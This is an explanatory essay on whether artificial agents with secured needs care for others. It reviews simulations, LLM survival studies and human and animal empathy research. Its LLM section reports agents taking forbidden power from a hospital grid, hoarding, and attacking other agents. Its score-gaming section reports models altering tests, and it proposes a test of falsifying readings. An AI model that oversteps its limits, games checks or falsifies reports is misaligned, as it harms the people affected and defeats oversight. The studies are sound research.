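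*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to turn the idea into a working method. Its main requirement comes from Hinton's November 2025 remark that AI must care about us more than about itself. The machine may pursue its own goals, but no matter how valuable they become, they must never give it sufficient reason to cross a "care boundary". In the numerical example above, such a boundary would remove the upper limit on s, because no amount of pleasure could make up for overriding the resident. The designers would have to define the boundary well enough that an agent much cleverer than they are couldn't find a harmful way around it.

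The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal instincts in people depend on body chemistry and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. An article on TechCentral.ie reports his view that a machine could at best simulate caring, which guarantees nothing once its incentives change. This is a fair objection to a machine that has only learned to act like a mother, but it is less clear that it applies to one whose reward depends on how people are doing, since its incentive to help would be part of its design. Other objections in the article are that Hinton's metaphor treats care as feminine and that the idea of a maternal instinct doesn't fit the varied reality of motherhood well.

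Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and friend of Hinton's, disagrees with him for another reason and calls for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) develops a similar concern. Drawing on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, it describes a good carer as someone who supports the other person's growing independence rather than aiming at a fixed result. Powerful AI could spoil people until they become passive. Obeying every request would not solve this, because a good carer sometimes has to go against what a person wants at the moment for their own good.

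A mother usually overrules her child less as the child grows up and becomes as capable as she is. People would never catch up with a superintelligence, so it might never see a reason to stop overruling them. Hinton's model explains why the stronger party might protect the weaker one, but offers little guidance on when the stronger party should give up control.

### Indifference and distortion

Suppose a resident falls in the night, some time after the upgrade. A robot that was kind only because it needed the staff may stay on its charger because it has nothing to gain by going, though it bears the resident no ill will. A robot with a strong Sympathy Reward will go. But if its respect for the resident's wishes is too weak, it may then make sure the resident never tries to walk alone again, or give them something that makes them happy to stay in bed.

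The staff would probably discover the neglect first, because a resident left on the floor has bruises in the morning and complains. A resident whom the robot has made content doesn't complain and may report being happier than ever. Feedback from residents would then count in the robot's favour, and a robot that kept learning from it would go further in making them content.

Indifference looks more dangerous than distorted sympathy in an agent powerful enough to take what it wants, because an indifferent agent would eventually find another use for the resources people live on. In extreme cases, such as hedonium, distorted sympathy can be just as deadly. In less extreme cases, the agent still responds to how people feel, so its designers may be able to redirect that motive. The designers of an indifferent agent would have to create such a motive, and by then the agent might have no reason to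 let them.

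## Experiments with artificial agents

Simulations can partly test how a caring agent differs from an indifferent one, because a programmer can build the same agent twice and give only one version a stake in its partner. Yoshida and Man did this with their coupling formula in three small worlds where one agent could feed another. None of their agents ever secured its own needs, but the simplest world makes it easy to work out what would happen if one did.

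### One agent with food and one without

Capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man simulated this with two agents, a Possessor that can reach the food and a Partner that can't. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step, an agent with High energy has a 1 in 10 chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until it eats. The Possessor chooses between EAT, which makes its own energy High, and PASS, which makes the Partner's energy High. The Partner has no choices. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends and the world restarts.

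An agent's drive in this world is D = −ln P*, where P* is the desirability of its state, 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. A High agent therefore has a drive of 0.05 and a Low agent a drive of 3.00. Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor 20 times under each of four conditions. When they coupled the agents, the Partner's drive counted half as much as the Possessor's own.

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Coupled | What the Possessor learned |
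|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | It rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | It rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | It passed food often, whether or not the Partner was Low |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | It passed food mostly when the Partner was Low |

Without coupling, the Possessor would never help its Partner in this world, because EAT is always the best choice for its own energy, whether or not it knows the Partner is hungry. The comparison between affective and full empathy is more informative. Coupling alone was enough to produce help, but the help was wasteful until the Possessor could also see when the Partner needed it.

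In the second world, the Partner sits at the left end of a corridor of five squares and the food is at the right end. Energy is now a continuous number with its set point at 0, as in the earlier worked examples, and it falls by 0.003 at each step. To help, the Possessor has to carry food the length of the corridor without eating it. Again, only coupled agents learned to do this. In later tests in this corridor, pairs without coupling lasted between 295 and 368 steps on average. A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats takes 333 steps to reach −1, where the episode ends, so these Possessors had probably learned to give their Partners almost nothing.

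### Agents that needed each other

The third world is a better test of care that arises from dependence, because the Possessor never needs its Partner's help in the first two. Two agents roam a two-dimensional field, and each can collect food, eat it, or pass it to the other when they are close together. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move. While both can move, each also has a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7 and disables it. A disabled agent loses 0.001 energy per step. If its partner brings no food, it reaches −1 after 300 steps, which ends the episode for both.

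Any agent that lived long enough would therefore need a rescuer. Coupled agents learned to help, but uncoupled agents still did not, even when they could observe their partner's energy. In one recorded sequence, an agent fetches a food pellet and brings it to its disabled partner, which can then move again. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, found the same pattern in an earlier version where a meal in the field added 0.3 instead of 0.1. They concluded that helping seems to require some motive beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

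This is direct evidence that agents can need each other and still not learn to help, but it is limited because the reward rule left out most of that dependence. The rule gives an agent no reward for staying alive at its set point, and Yoshida and Man describe no separate penalty for the end of an episode. An agent could therefore lose its only rescuer, and die as a result, with little loss of reward.

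The agents also discounted rewards by 1 per cent for every step of delay. A future rescue is therefore worth only about 5 per cent of its eventual value, averaged over all the times when an agent's next accident might come. An uncoupled agent even has a slight reason to leave its partner where it is, because accidents happen only while both agents can move. With coupling, the first meal takes the partner from −0.7 to −0.6 and immediately earns the rescuer a reward of 100 × 0.5 × (0.49 − 0.36) = 6.5.

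A more far-sighted agent that lost something by dying might learn to rescue its partner without any coupling. That would fit Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument about long horizons, but the agent's care would still come from its dependence on its partner.

### A Possessor that never goes hungry

Yoshida and Man did not run the case closest to the upgraded care robot, in which the Possessor's energy stays High whatever it does, but their first world is simple enough to work out the result by hand. Without coupling, the Possessor's drive stays at 0.05, so no action brings it any reward. With coupling, feeding a Low Partner still lowers its drive by 0.5 × (3.00 − 0.05), or about 1.47, and the Possessor no longer gives up food it might need.

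The table gives the extra reward a Possessor with High energy can expect on the next step if it chooses PASS instead of EAT, with the scaling constant β set to 1.

| Partner's energy | Coupled, can go hungry | Coupled, never hungry | Uncoupled, never hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1.18 | +1.47 | 0 |
| High | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |

A Possessor that can go hungry takes a 1 in 10 risk of dropping to Low whenever it passes its food, an average loss of 0.29. It accepts that risk to feed a hungry Partner, but when both agents are High, it eats, because its own hunger counts twice as much as the Partner's. Once the Possessor can't go hungry, it does better to pass food in both cases. Security would therefore lead it to prevent its Partner's hunger as well as relieve it.

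The uncoupled Possessor might look kind without caring about the Partner. The training method adds a small bonus for varied choices, which would tend to push an agent with no preference towards choosing EAT and PASS equally often. At that rate, only about one hungry spell in a thousand would last the ten steps that end the episode. The Possessor would choose PASS just as often if the food poisoned the Partner. In the corridor, where helping takes a series of correct moves, random choices would seldom feed the Partner.

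This variation removes only the Possessor's hunger, but a real upgrade would probably also give a robot new things to do. Even under coupling, whether the agent helps depends on what other rewards are available. If the secured Possessor could spend every step on some other activity worth 2 units, it would never stop to feed the Partner for a reward of 1.47.

### Learning to read another's hunger

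In the experiments described so far, the simulator gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy. A robot would have to estimate it from a face or a voice. Yoshida and Man therefore added an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network, the same in both agents, computes from an agent's energy. The Possessor knows its own energy and expression, so it can learn to infer energy from expression. It then applies this decoder to the Partner's expression and uses the estimated hunger in the coupling formula.

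They compared trained decoders with untrained ones in the corridor, again with 20 runs per condition. The figures are the average number of steps the pair survived, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Full empathy, observing the raw expression (type A) | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full empathy, observing the decoded energy (type B) | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |
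| Affective empathy only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Cognitive empathy only, type A | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |

The intervals are wide, but those for trained and untrained decoders don't overlap under full empathy, so training clearly helped there. They do overlap under affective empathy, so the apparent benefit could be due to chance. Without coupling, a good decoder made no difference. Surprisingly, coupled agents with an untrained decoder kept their Partners alive much longer than uncoupled agents. Yoshida and Man suspect that this is related to energy being a continuous variable in the corridor, since it did not happen in the first world. An untrained decoder is a random function, and in some runs its output may by chance rise and fall with the Partner's real hunger.

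The decoder learns from the Possessor's own changing energy, so an agent that had never lacked anything would have little to train it on. The decoder would see only one expression, always paired with an energy of 0, and would most easily learn that every expression means 0. If the agent then saw a starving Partner, it would estimate both the Partner's energy and its drive as 0. The coupling would still pass on half of that estimated drive, but half of 0 is 0, so the agent would have no reason to help.

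Nobody has tested this. The untrained decoder is only a rough substitute for the decoder of an agent that had always been secure, because its errors are random, whereas such an agent would consistently see others as fine. An agent that became secure later in life would start with a working decoder, but the decoder could gradually stop working if the agent kept retraining it only on its own recent, uneventful states. Its designers could prevent that by freezing the decoder or keeping the old data.

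The method works because both agents express hunger in exactly the same way. A robot doesn't express a low battery the way a person expresses the pain of a broken hip, so most designers of care robots would need other data. They could train the robot on data from people who report how they feel, and its knowledge of distress then wouldn't depend on its own needs.

### Opening the fence for a pet

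An agent can also do another creature some good without any term for that creature's needs. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed the maximum occupancy principle, which says that agents try to do and experience as many different things as possible over the long run. At each step their agent's reward is

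α × (variety of its actions) + β × (variety of what happens next)

where both kinds of variety are entropies, which are higher when there are more possibilities and their chances are more equal. The β in this formula is a weight and has nothing to do with the scaling constant in the homeostatic rule. These agents avoid death because a dead agent has no variety ahead of it, and they look for food only to be able to keep moving.

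In one simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the agent shares a space with a pet that moves at random. A lever in the corner opens and closes a fence, which confines the pet but not the agent. The pet's position is part of the state that follows each of the agent's actions. With α = 1 and β = 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it had started. With β = 1, the fence was open nearly all the time. By mostly leaving the lever alone, the agent gave up some variety in its own actions, and the pet had more room. The researchers describe this as a basic form of altruism.

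The paper mentions no food or danger in the pet's world, so the agent behaved this way with nothing to fear for itself. Its interest in the pet also has no set stopping point. This makes the result relevant to an agent with secured needs, but the agent values unpredictability. The pet's random movement adds to the agent's reward whether or not the pet likes being free. The agent could gain as much reward from a pet running about in panic as from a happy one, and would gain none from a pet that slept all day beside an open gate.

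Another of their simulations contains a room where the agent's own movements have random results. Raising β attracted agents to that room, although far-sighted ones spent less time there because they couldn't reliably get food. The weight that led an agent to open the fence for the pet therefore also makes it seek out randomness. In a nursing home, this weight might encourage a robot to unlock doors, but the robot would gain little from a resident who wanted a quiet, regular life.

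### Language models in scarcity and plenty

Researchers have compared scarcity with plenty mainly in agents built on language models. A program repeatedly describes a situation to the model in words and carries out the action the model chooses. The agent's energy is a number in that description. In *The Energy Society* (2026), this number is tied to something slightly more real, because agents use up their budget by generating text and stop operating when it runs out. The paper still uses "survival" only as an analogy.

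In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of the same model into a simulation called DECIDE-SIM, where each agent's goal is to survive for 13 turns. Each agent loses one unit of power per turn and needs 12.5 units to reach the end. It can draw up to 5 units at a time from a small shared battery, or give some of its power to another agent. It can also take 10 units from a city grid, which the prompt forbids because the grid supplies hospitals and homes. Agents start with 10, 15 or 30 units. Those with 15 or 30 can survive without taking any more, so their needs are secure from the start.

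The table gives the average number of times per run that the four agents together took power from the grid, for six of the eleven models. The maximum possible was 52 turns.

| Model | Start with 10 units | Start with 15 units | Start with 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 21.0 | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.3 | 27.6 | 19.7 |
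| o4-mini | 34.2 | 30.8 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 34.3 | 24.7 |

Having ample power reduced the harm done by the most harmful models but did not come close to ending it. Agents running on o4-mini still took power from hospitals on about half their turns, even with more than twice the power they needed. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever did so, even when only 45 per cent of them survived. The choice of model affected behaviour more than the amount of power did. Models with the same starting power differed significantly in their behaviour in about 84 per cent of pairwise comparisons.

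An agent can also have enough and still act as if it does not. On turn 5 of one run, an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash had 16 units of power, easily enough to reach the end, but reasoned that its power was "dangerously low" and took more from the grid. The prompt made survival the agent's primary goal but did not specify how much power was sufficient, which may explain some of the hoarding.

Agents almost never gave each other power, which Mohammadi and Yavari regard as a striking lack of cooperation. This is weak evidence of that when power was plentiful, since no agent needed any from the others, but stronger evidence when it was scarce. All four agents would have survived if each had drawn exactly 2.5 units from the shared battery, yet more than half of the Claude 3.5 Haiku agents died, and none gave any power away.

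Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave agents no goal. They described a grid with food and told the agents they could move, reproduce, share energy, or kill other agents and take their energy. Where food was abundant, agents often shared, though this varied by model. GPT-4o agents shared a lot and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly tried to reproduce and shared little. GPT-4.1-mini agents also settled down once they had plenty of energy, whereas GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

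Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared in 83 per cent. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model. When the prompt also told the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami read this as a sign of genuine survival instincts in the original condition. It could equally mean that the model continues whatever kind of story the prompt seems to begin.

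Other studies have produced mixed results on whether abundance makes agents kinder. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents shared energy under all conditions, but aggression and territorial behaviour were highest where resources were abundant, and moderate scarcity encouraged coordination. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), by contrast, agents had a limited number of turns in which to complete their own tasks and do favours for another agent. The rate of favours fell from 86 per cent with 15 turns to 43 per cent with 8 and zero with 4, while the agents still completed 98 per cent of their own tasks.

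With 4 turns and an explicit instruction to help when possible, the rate went back up to 87 per cent. The agents had therefore been able to help all along but lacked a reason that could compete with their own task. This resembles the effect of coupling in Yoshida and Man's agents, although an instruction in a prompt is not a drive. Instructions can also discourage helping. *Survival Games* (2025) put a robot controlled by a language model among two simulated humans with too little food, and told it either to keep everyone alive or to put its own survival first. Mohammadi and Yavari cite the study as evidence that such behaviour depends heavily on the prompt.

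These results are a poor guide to how agents with bodily needs behave once those needs are met. The models learned from human writing, which contains many stories about starving people who steal, rich people who give, and rich people who steal. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may behave differently. The experiments do show that removing scarcity doesn't reliably remove harm, at least in agents whose designers set no limit on how much they should seek.

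### Guilt as a number

Mohammadi and Yavari also gave two of the worst offenders, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, an artificial conscience. As with Damasio's "health" variable, the designers decide which actions disturb it. One number, labelled cortisol, jumps by 10 when an agent takes power from the grid, then falls by 1 each turn. While cortisol is high, the agent's description of its situation includes a statement that it feels guilty and has an impulse to correct its mistake. A second number, labelled endorphin, rises when agents give or receive power or meet at the discussion table.

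When power was scarce, activating both numbers reduced Gemini's use of the grid from 36.0 times per run to 8.2, and Qwen's from 31.3 to 6.9. Guilt accounted for most of the drop, since Gemini used the grid 8.8 times with only the cortisol number active and 33.1 times with only the endorphin number. Mohammadi and Yavari also report that cooperative behaviour rose by more than 1,000 per cent, but nearly all of Gemini's increase under scarcity was in messages and invitations. Its gifts of power rose from none to 2.3 per run.

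The paper describes the agents' apologies and gifts as emerging without explicit instruction. That seems too strong, since the agents read that they had an impulse to make amends. The gifts also went to other agents rather than to the people in hospitals and homes who were harmed, and the simulation offered no way to return power to those people. An agent could therefore feel that it had made amends even though its victims got nothing back.

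For comparison, Mohammadi and Yavari put the same feelings into the prompt as fixed rules. Agents then knew in advance that they would feel guilty, and some planned to use the grid first and make up for it later, so the expected guilt did not stop them. The researchers call this pattern "Transactional Morality". In scarcity, Qwen used the grid 20.8 times per run under these rules, three times as often as with the changing numbers.

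Qwen's behaviour under the fixed rules also changed with its resources. These rules described giving or receiving power at the table as satisfying for the agents.

| Qwen 2.5 72B with fixed rules about feelings | Start with 10 units | Start with 15 units | Start with 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of the grid per run | 20.8 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Gifts of power per run | 1.9 | 9.6 | 19.4 |

Less harm and more generosity as an agent has more to spare is what one would hope for from a secure agent, but the Qwen agents were most generous when nobody needed anything and gave least when a gift could have kept another agent alive. Those that started with 30 units all survived without any gifts when they had no such rules. Gemini's gifts showed no such trend, staying between 4.1 and 5.5 per run. For Qwen, at least, the satisfaction attached to giving seems to have encouraged gifts more than attention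 to what others lacked did.

### Gaming a score

During 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators reported that language models sometimes raise their score on a task without doing the task. For example, a model may change the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code. These reports make it harder to dismiss the theory of tampering as a concern only about hypothetical agents. Existing systems sometimes manipulate a measure when that is easier than achieving what it stands for, and they can do so without a body, drive or feeling to protect.

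A model that changes a test has usually altered only a file it can access, not the process that trained it. It may do this because training rewarded similar shortcuts. Changing the test doesn't establish that the model wants reward for its own sake, or that it would change its own reward function if it could.

Score-gaming also can't show how bodily needs affect an agent's temptation to tamper with its readings. A model loses nothing when a test wrongly reports success, because it doesn't rely on the code. A care robot that misreads a resident's pain is in a similar position, whereas one that misreads its own battery could run out of power. The reports of score-gaming therefore support the worry about false readings of other people, but they can't show whether the risk of breaking down would stop an agent from falsifying readings of its own state.

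A small change to Yoshida and Man's first world could test this. The Possessor would get two new actions, one that permanently fixes its reading of its own energy at High and one that does the same to its reading of the Partner's energy. The experimenters would also need to penalise the Possessor when its own starvation ends the episode, since otherwise it would have little reason to avoid either action. If vulnerability deters an agent only from falsifying its reading of itself, a coupled Possessor should learn to leave that reading alone and falsify its reading of the Partner. Repeating the test with a Possessor that can never go hungry would show whether security makes it less likely to falsify its reading of the Partner, or only more likely to falsify its reading of itself.

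## Experiments that remove pain or distress in people and animals

The thought experiment with Yoshida and Man's decoder suggested that an agent that had never lacked anything would have little from which to learn what hunger looks like in someone else. People born with congenital insensitivity to pain are in a similar position with respect to pain. In this rare inherited condition, the small nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals fail to do so. If people could develop concern for others' pain only from their own experience of pain, those born with this condition should have very little such concern.

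### People who have never felt pain

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared patients who have this condition with people who feel pain normally. There were twelve patients, according to *Misery and Empathy*, a blog post about the study (Neurocritic, 2006). None of the patients grimaced or pulled away when the researchers pricked, squeezed, heated or chilled their skin. They then judged how much various things would hurt other people.

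| What the patients judged | How they compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Descriptions in words, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller | No difference |
| Faces showing pain | Very similar |
| Video clips of accidents, with no visible face and no cry | Lower and more variable ratings, and a weaker unpleasant reaction of their own |

The patients also scored about the same as the control group on a questionnaire about how strongly they share other people's feelings. They had evidently learned from other people which things hurt and what a face in pain looks like. They had more trouble judging someone's pain from the event alone, such as a skateboarder landing on his back.

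A care robot that resembled these patients would make its worst mistakes with a resident who has fallen and lies silent. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to describe pain or call for help, so these mistakes would affect the people least able to correct them.

General empathy seemed to make up for some of the missing experience. Patients who scored higher on the empathy questionnaire gave higher pain ratings for both the faces and the accidents, while the control group showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people who have never felt pain can still empathize with it, but may greatly underestimate it unless they are empathic enough to compensate. This fits the view that noticing distress and being moved by it are partly separate, and that someone who is already concerned will work harder to notice.

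Twelve people are too few to settle the question. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the study can detect only strong links and will tend to exaggerate the ones it finds. The influence could also run the other way, if patients who understood pain better came to think of themselves as more empathic.

In 2009 Danziger and two colleagues scanned the brains of people with the condition while they watched others in pain. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, reports that the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex responded in both patients and control participants. These regions also respond when most people are in pain themselves. A summary by the British Psychological Society adds that, among patients but not controls, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in midline regions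 that help people take another person's perspective. The researchers thought the patients might be using perspective-taking to compensate for being unable to simulate the sensation.

People do something similar when they sympathise with an experience they can't have. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, the pain researcher Marco Loggia, who was not involved in the study, asks how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can feel for a dog with a hurt tail. He suggests that the same brain regions may explain it.

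Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes* describes Paul, who has never felt pain and says he has "a hard time showing empathy to someone who is in pain". As a child he broke his own fingers when his parents refused him a snack before dinner. This is one anecdote, but it is consistent with the wide variation among Danziger's patients.

Paul's broken fingers also show that these patients are far from having secured their needs. They need to avoid harm as much as anyone, but because they can't feel an injury, they are more likely to make it worse, which leaves them more vulnerable than most people. They also feel hunger, fear and grief, and if Byrnes is right, they have the same inborn social drives as anyone else. The studies therefore count against the claim that an agent must have suffered a particular harm to care about it in others, but they can't show whether an agent that had never suffered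 at all would care about anyone.

### Placebo painkillers

Unlike Danziger's patients, who have never felt pain, the upgraded care robot has felt need and then stops feeling it. Experiments that dull pain for an hour or two in ordinary people are closer to its situation in this respect. They also avoid the problem that the patients' brains may have developed unusually after a lifetime without pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises this possibility and reports an experiment that used hypnosis to dull pain temporarily.

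Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, gave participants a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. A doctor told them it was an expensive and highly effective painkiller. The researchers then secretly turned down the electric shocks so that the pill seemed to work. In the main task, participants either received a shock to the hand or saw a picture of another person's face while that person supposedly received one. This person was an actor who received no shocks. Participants knew she had taken no pill, so they had no reason to think her shocks hurt any less.

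People who had taken the pill still rated her pain lower than the control group did, and felt less discomfort when she was shocked. The researchers measured the differences with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The pill lowered participants' own pain by 0.79, their rating of her pain by 0.52 and their discomfort by 0.44. Activity in the insula and mid-cingulate regions also fell, by 0.46 for their own pain and 0.40 for hers.

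A second experiment tested whether the two effects had a common chemical cause. When people believe they have taken a painkiller, their bodies can release natural opioids, which reduce pain. Naltrexone blocks the receptors that opioids act on. Rütgen and colleagues gave 50 more people the same false painkiller and gave half of them naltrexone as well. In that half, both their own pain and their response to the other person's pain returned to about normal. The researchers note that naltrexone may have restored empathy only indirectly, by restoring people's own pain. This indirect explanation would be more worrying for a machine whose own distress has stopped, because its concern for others would depend on distress it no longer has.

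The exclusions in the first experiment may inflate these results. Rütgen and colleagues excluded ten people from the placebo group because the pill had not worked on them. The control group took no pill, so nobody could be excluded from it for this reason. The people left in the placebo group were therefore more suggestible on average than the control group, and suggestible people may have guessed that they should report less of everything.

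Later work from the same laboratory in Vienna has had mixed results. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, gave a placebo painkiller to 45 people and compared them with 45 others. The pill again reduced people's own pain, but it did not significantly change how they rated another person's pain or how much that pain bothered them. By a rough calculation, a study of this size would miss a true effect of 0.52 about three times in ten, so the result weakens the earlier finding but does not refute it.

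In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to rule out the influence of beliefs about painkillers. They told 35 people that their pills would improve a brain scan, then gave each person naltrexone in one session and a placebo in the other. They expected naltrexone to increase both pain and empathy. Instead, participants on naltrexone found shocks less painful and felt less discomfort when another person received them. Naltrexone had no clear effect on how long participants could keep a hand in cold water.

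| Experiment | Own pain | Rating of the other's pain | Discomfort at the other's pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rütgen and colleagues: placebo painkiller, 102 people | −0.79 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| Rütgen and colleagues: naltrexone added to the placebo painkiller, 50 people | +0.62 | +0.70 | +0.63 |
| Hartmann and colleagues: placebo painkiller, 90 people | Lower | −0.15 at most, not significant | −0.15 at most, not significant |
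| Braunstein and colleagues: naltrexone without a painkiller story, 35 people | −0.43 | −0.21, not significant | −0.36 |

In three of the four experiments, people's discomfort at another's pain rose or fell with their own pain, even when the direction surprised the researchers. This is moderately good evidence that the two are linked, at least over an hour or so. But Braunstein and colleagues note that the placebo findings come from their own laboratory and have not been independently replicated. *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia*, a study by a different group, may provide some support, as it reports reductions in both kinds of pain.

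The link seems to concern how bad pain feels rather than where it is. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (2021), Hartmann, Riva and colleagues in Vienna also used a placebo gel that appeared to numb only one part of the body. They found no matching loss of empathy for pain in that part of someone else's body. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a robot to understand people through its own states, because it suggests that the robot wouldn't need a humanlike body. It would need something comparable to feeling bad, which the upgrade might suppress.

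### Paracetamol

In 2016, the psychologists Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way tested how paracetamol, a non-opioid painkiller (called acetaminophen in the US and often sold as Tylenol), affects empathy. Fortune (2016) reports that their first experiment had 80 students, half of whom took the drug, and their second had 114. The students read about people in painful situations and rated how those people felt. In the second experiment, they also heard an unpleasant blast of noise and rated how bad it would be for someone else.

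Students who had taken paracetamol rated other people's pain as less severe. Mischkowski says in an Ohio State University account that when you have taken the drug, other people's pain "doesn't seem as big of a deal to you".

Paracetamol may also dull the pleasure people take in others' good fortune. In *A Social Analgesic?*, Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019) gave people 1,000 milligrams of the drug or a placebo. According to Ohio University's *OHIO study* (2019), the 114 participants read about people having uplifting experiences. Those on paracetamol felt less pleasure and less empathy, but they judged the experiences to be just as pleasant for the people in the stories.

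This pattern fits the idea that a secured agent would keep its knowledge of other people but lose some of the feeling that goes with it. The pattern doesn't appear in every study, though, because people's estimates of others' pain also fell in the 2016 experiments and the first placebo experiments. The same three psychologists ran both paracetamol studies, so the 2019 result extends the earlier one but doesn't independently confirm it.

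### Feeling less and helping less

People who give lower empathy ratings don't necessarily care less. A nurse who rates the pain of an injection as 3 instead of 5 may be more accurate and look after the patient just as well. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also measured what people would do to spare someone else pain.

Participants made 75 choices between resting and squeezing a hand grip. If they rested, the other person supposedly received six shocks. Squeezing, which required between 30 and 70 per cent of the participant's maximum strength, reduced that number by one to five. The other person was again an actor who received no shocks.

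Taking the placebo painkiller had no significant effect on how often people helped overall. The placebo group helped less often only when a squeeze would spare the other person a single shock. When it could spare her five, the two groups behaved almost identically. When they did help, people in the placebo group squeezed slightly less hard, with an average force score of 0.43 against the control group's 0.44. They made as much effort as the control group when a squeeze could earn them money, so the pill had probably not made them generally weaker or lazier.

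The study's title, which says that placebo analgesia reduces costly helping, is therefore stronger than its results. Hartmann and colleagues preregistered their prediction that the pill would affect helping, but left open whether the effect would depend on the number of shocks. They suggest that a serious need creates a strong sense of obligation that a painkiller can't weaken, whereas in trivial cases people rely more on their feelings. If this applied to the care robot, it would still go to a resident who had fallen but would no longer straighten a pillow. The experiment offers only weak support for that prediction, which also depends on a sense of obligation that the robot may not have.

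How much a shock hurt a participant was unrelated to how often they helped (correlation 0.03), but people who felt worse when the other person was shocked helped somewhat more often (correlation 0.22). Hartmann and colleagues argue that the pill affected helping through this discomfort. However, they did not plan the analysis behind this claim in advance, and the pill's overall effect on helping was not significant.

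If the correlations are right, they favour coupling over care from shared feeling. People's willingness to help was weakly related to how much another's pain bothered them, and hardly at all to their own sensitivity to pain. The placebo experiments give some reason to doubt that the two are fully separate, because they may use some of the same mechanisms in the human brain.

All these experiments are also limited as a guide to the upgraded robot, because the participants had felt pain all their lives and knew the pill would wear off by evening. A robot with a perfect charger may have no cause for alarm for decades.

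### Calm rats and trapped companions

In rats, researchers can use a stronger drug and observe behavior instead of relying on questionnaires. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) shut one rat in a narrow container with a door that opens only from the outside. Over repeated sessions, a free rat that lives with the trapped one usually learns to open the door. The researchers gave some of the free rats midazolam, which reduces anxiety, to test whether the free rat's own emotional reaction moves it to help.

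Rats on midazolam freed their companions less often but still opened a container of chocolate, so the drug had not made them too drowsy or clumsy to work the door, or unable to learn how. Drugs of this class also tend to make rats eat more, however, so midazolam may have made the chocolate more attractive. The comparison is therefore better evidence against a general loss of ability than against a change in what the rats wanted.

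The untreated rats are just as relevant to an agent that has secured its needs. They had food and water, weren't trapped, and gained no safety from a companion's release, but they still helped. In the coupling formula, their D_self was already low, and helping fell when a calming drug reduced the part of D that came from the companion. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that anxiety helps keep people's attention on a suffering friend.

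This reading assumes that rats open the door because the companion's distress affects them, but they might just want company. The review *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* counters that rats free trapped partners even when the apparatus then keeps the two apart, and only when the trapped partner is stressed. But *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour in ants that also covers rodents, describes rats that learned to free a companion and then kept opening the container just as often when it was empty. Opening it may have become a habit for those rats.

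In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) trained rats to open a container's door before any rat was trapped inside. The rats then opened it faster and more often when it held a companion than when it was empty. Habit can't explain that difference, but a desire for company could.

Many changes to the brain can also interfere with helping, so a drug that reduces helping hasn't necessarily removed distress. *The entactogen MDMA (3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, “Ecstasy”) disrupts helping behaviour* reports that rats became worse at rescuing another rat from a pool of water when they were on MDMA, which people take partly because it makes them feel close to others.

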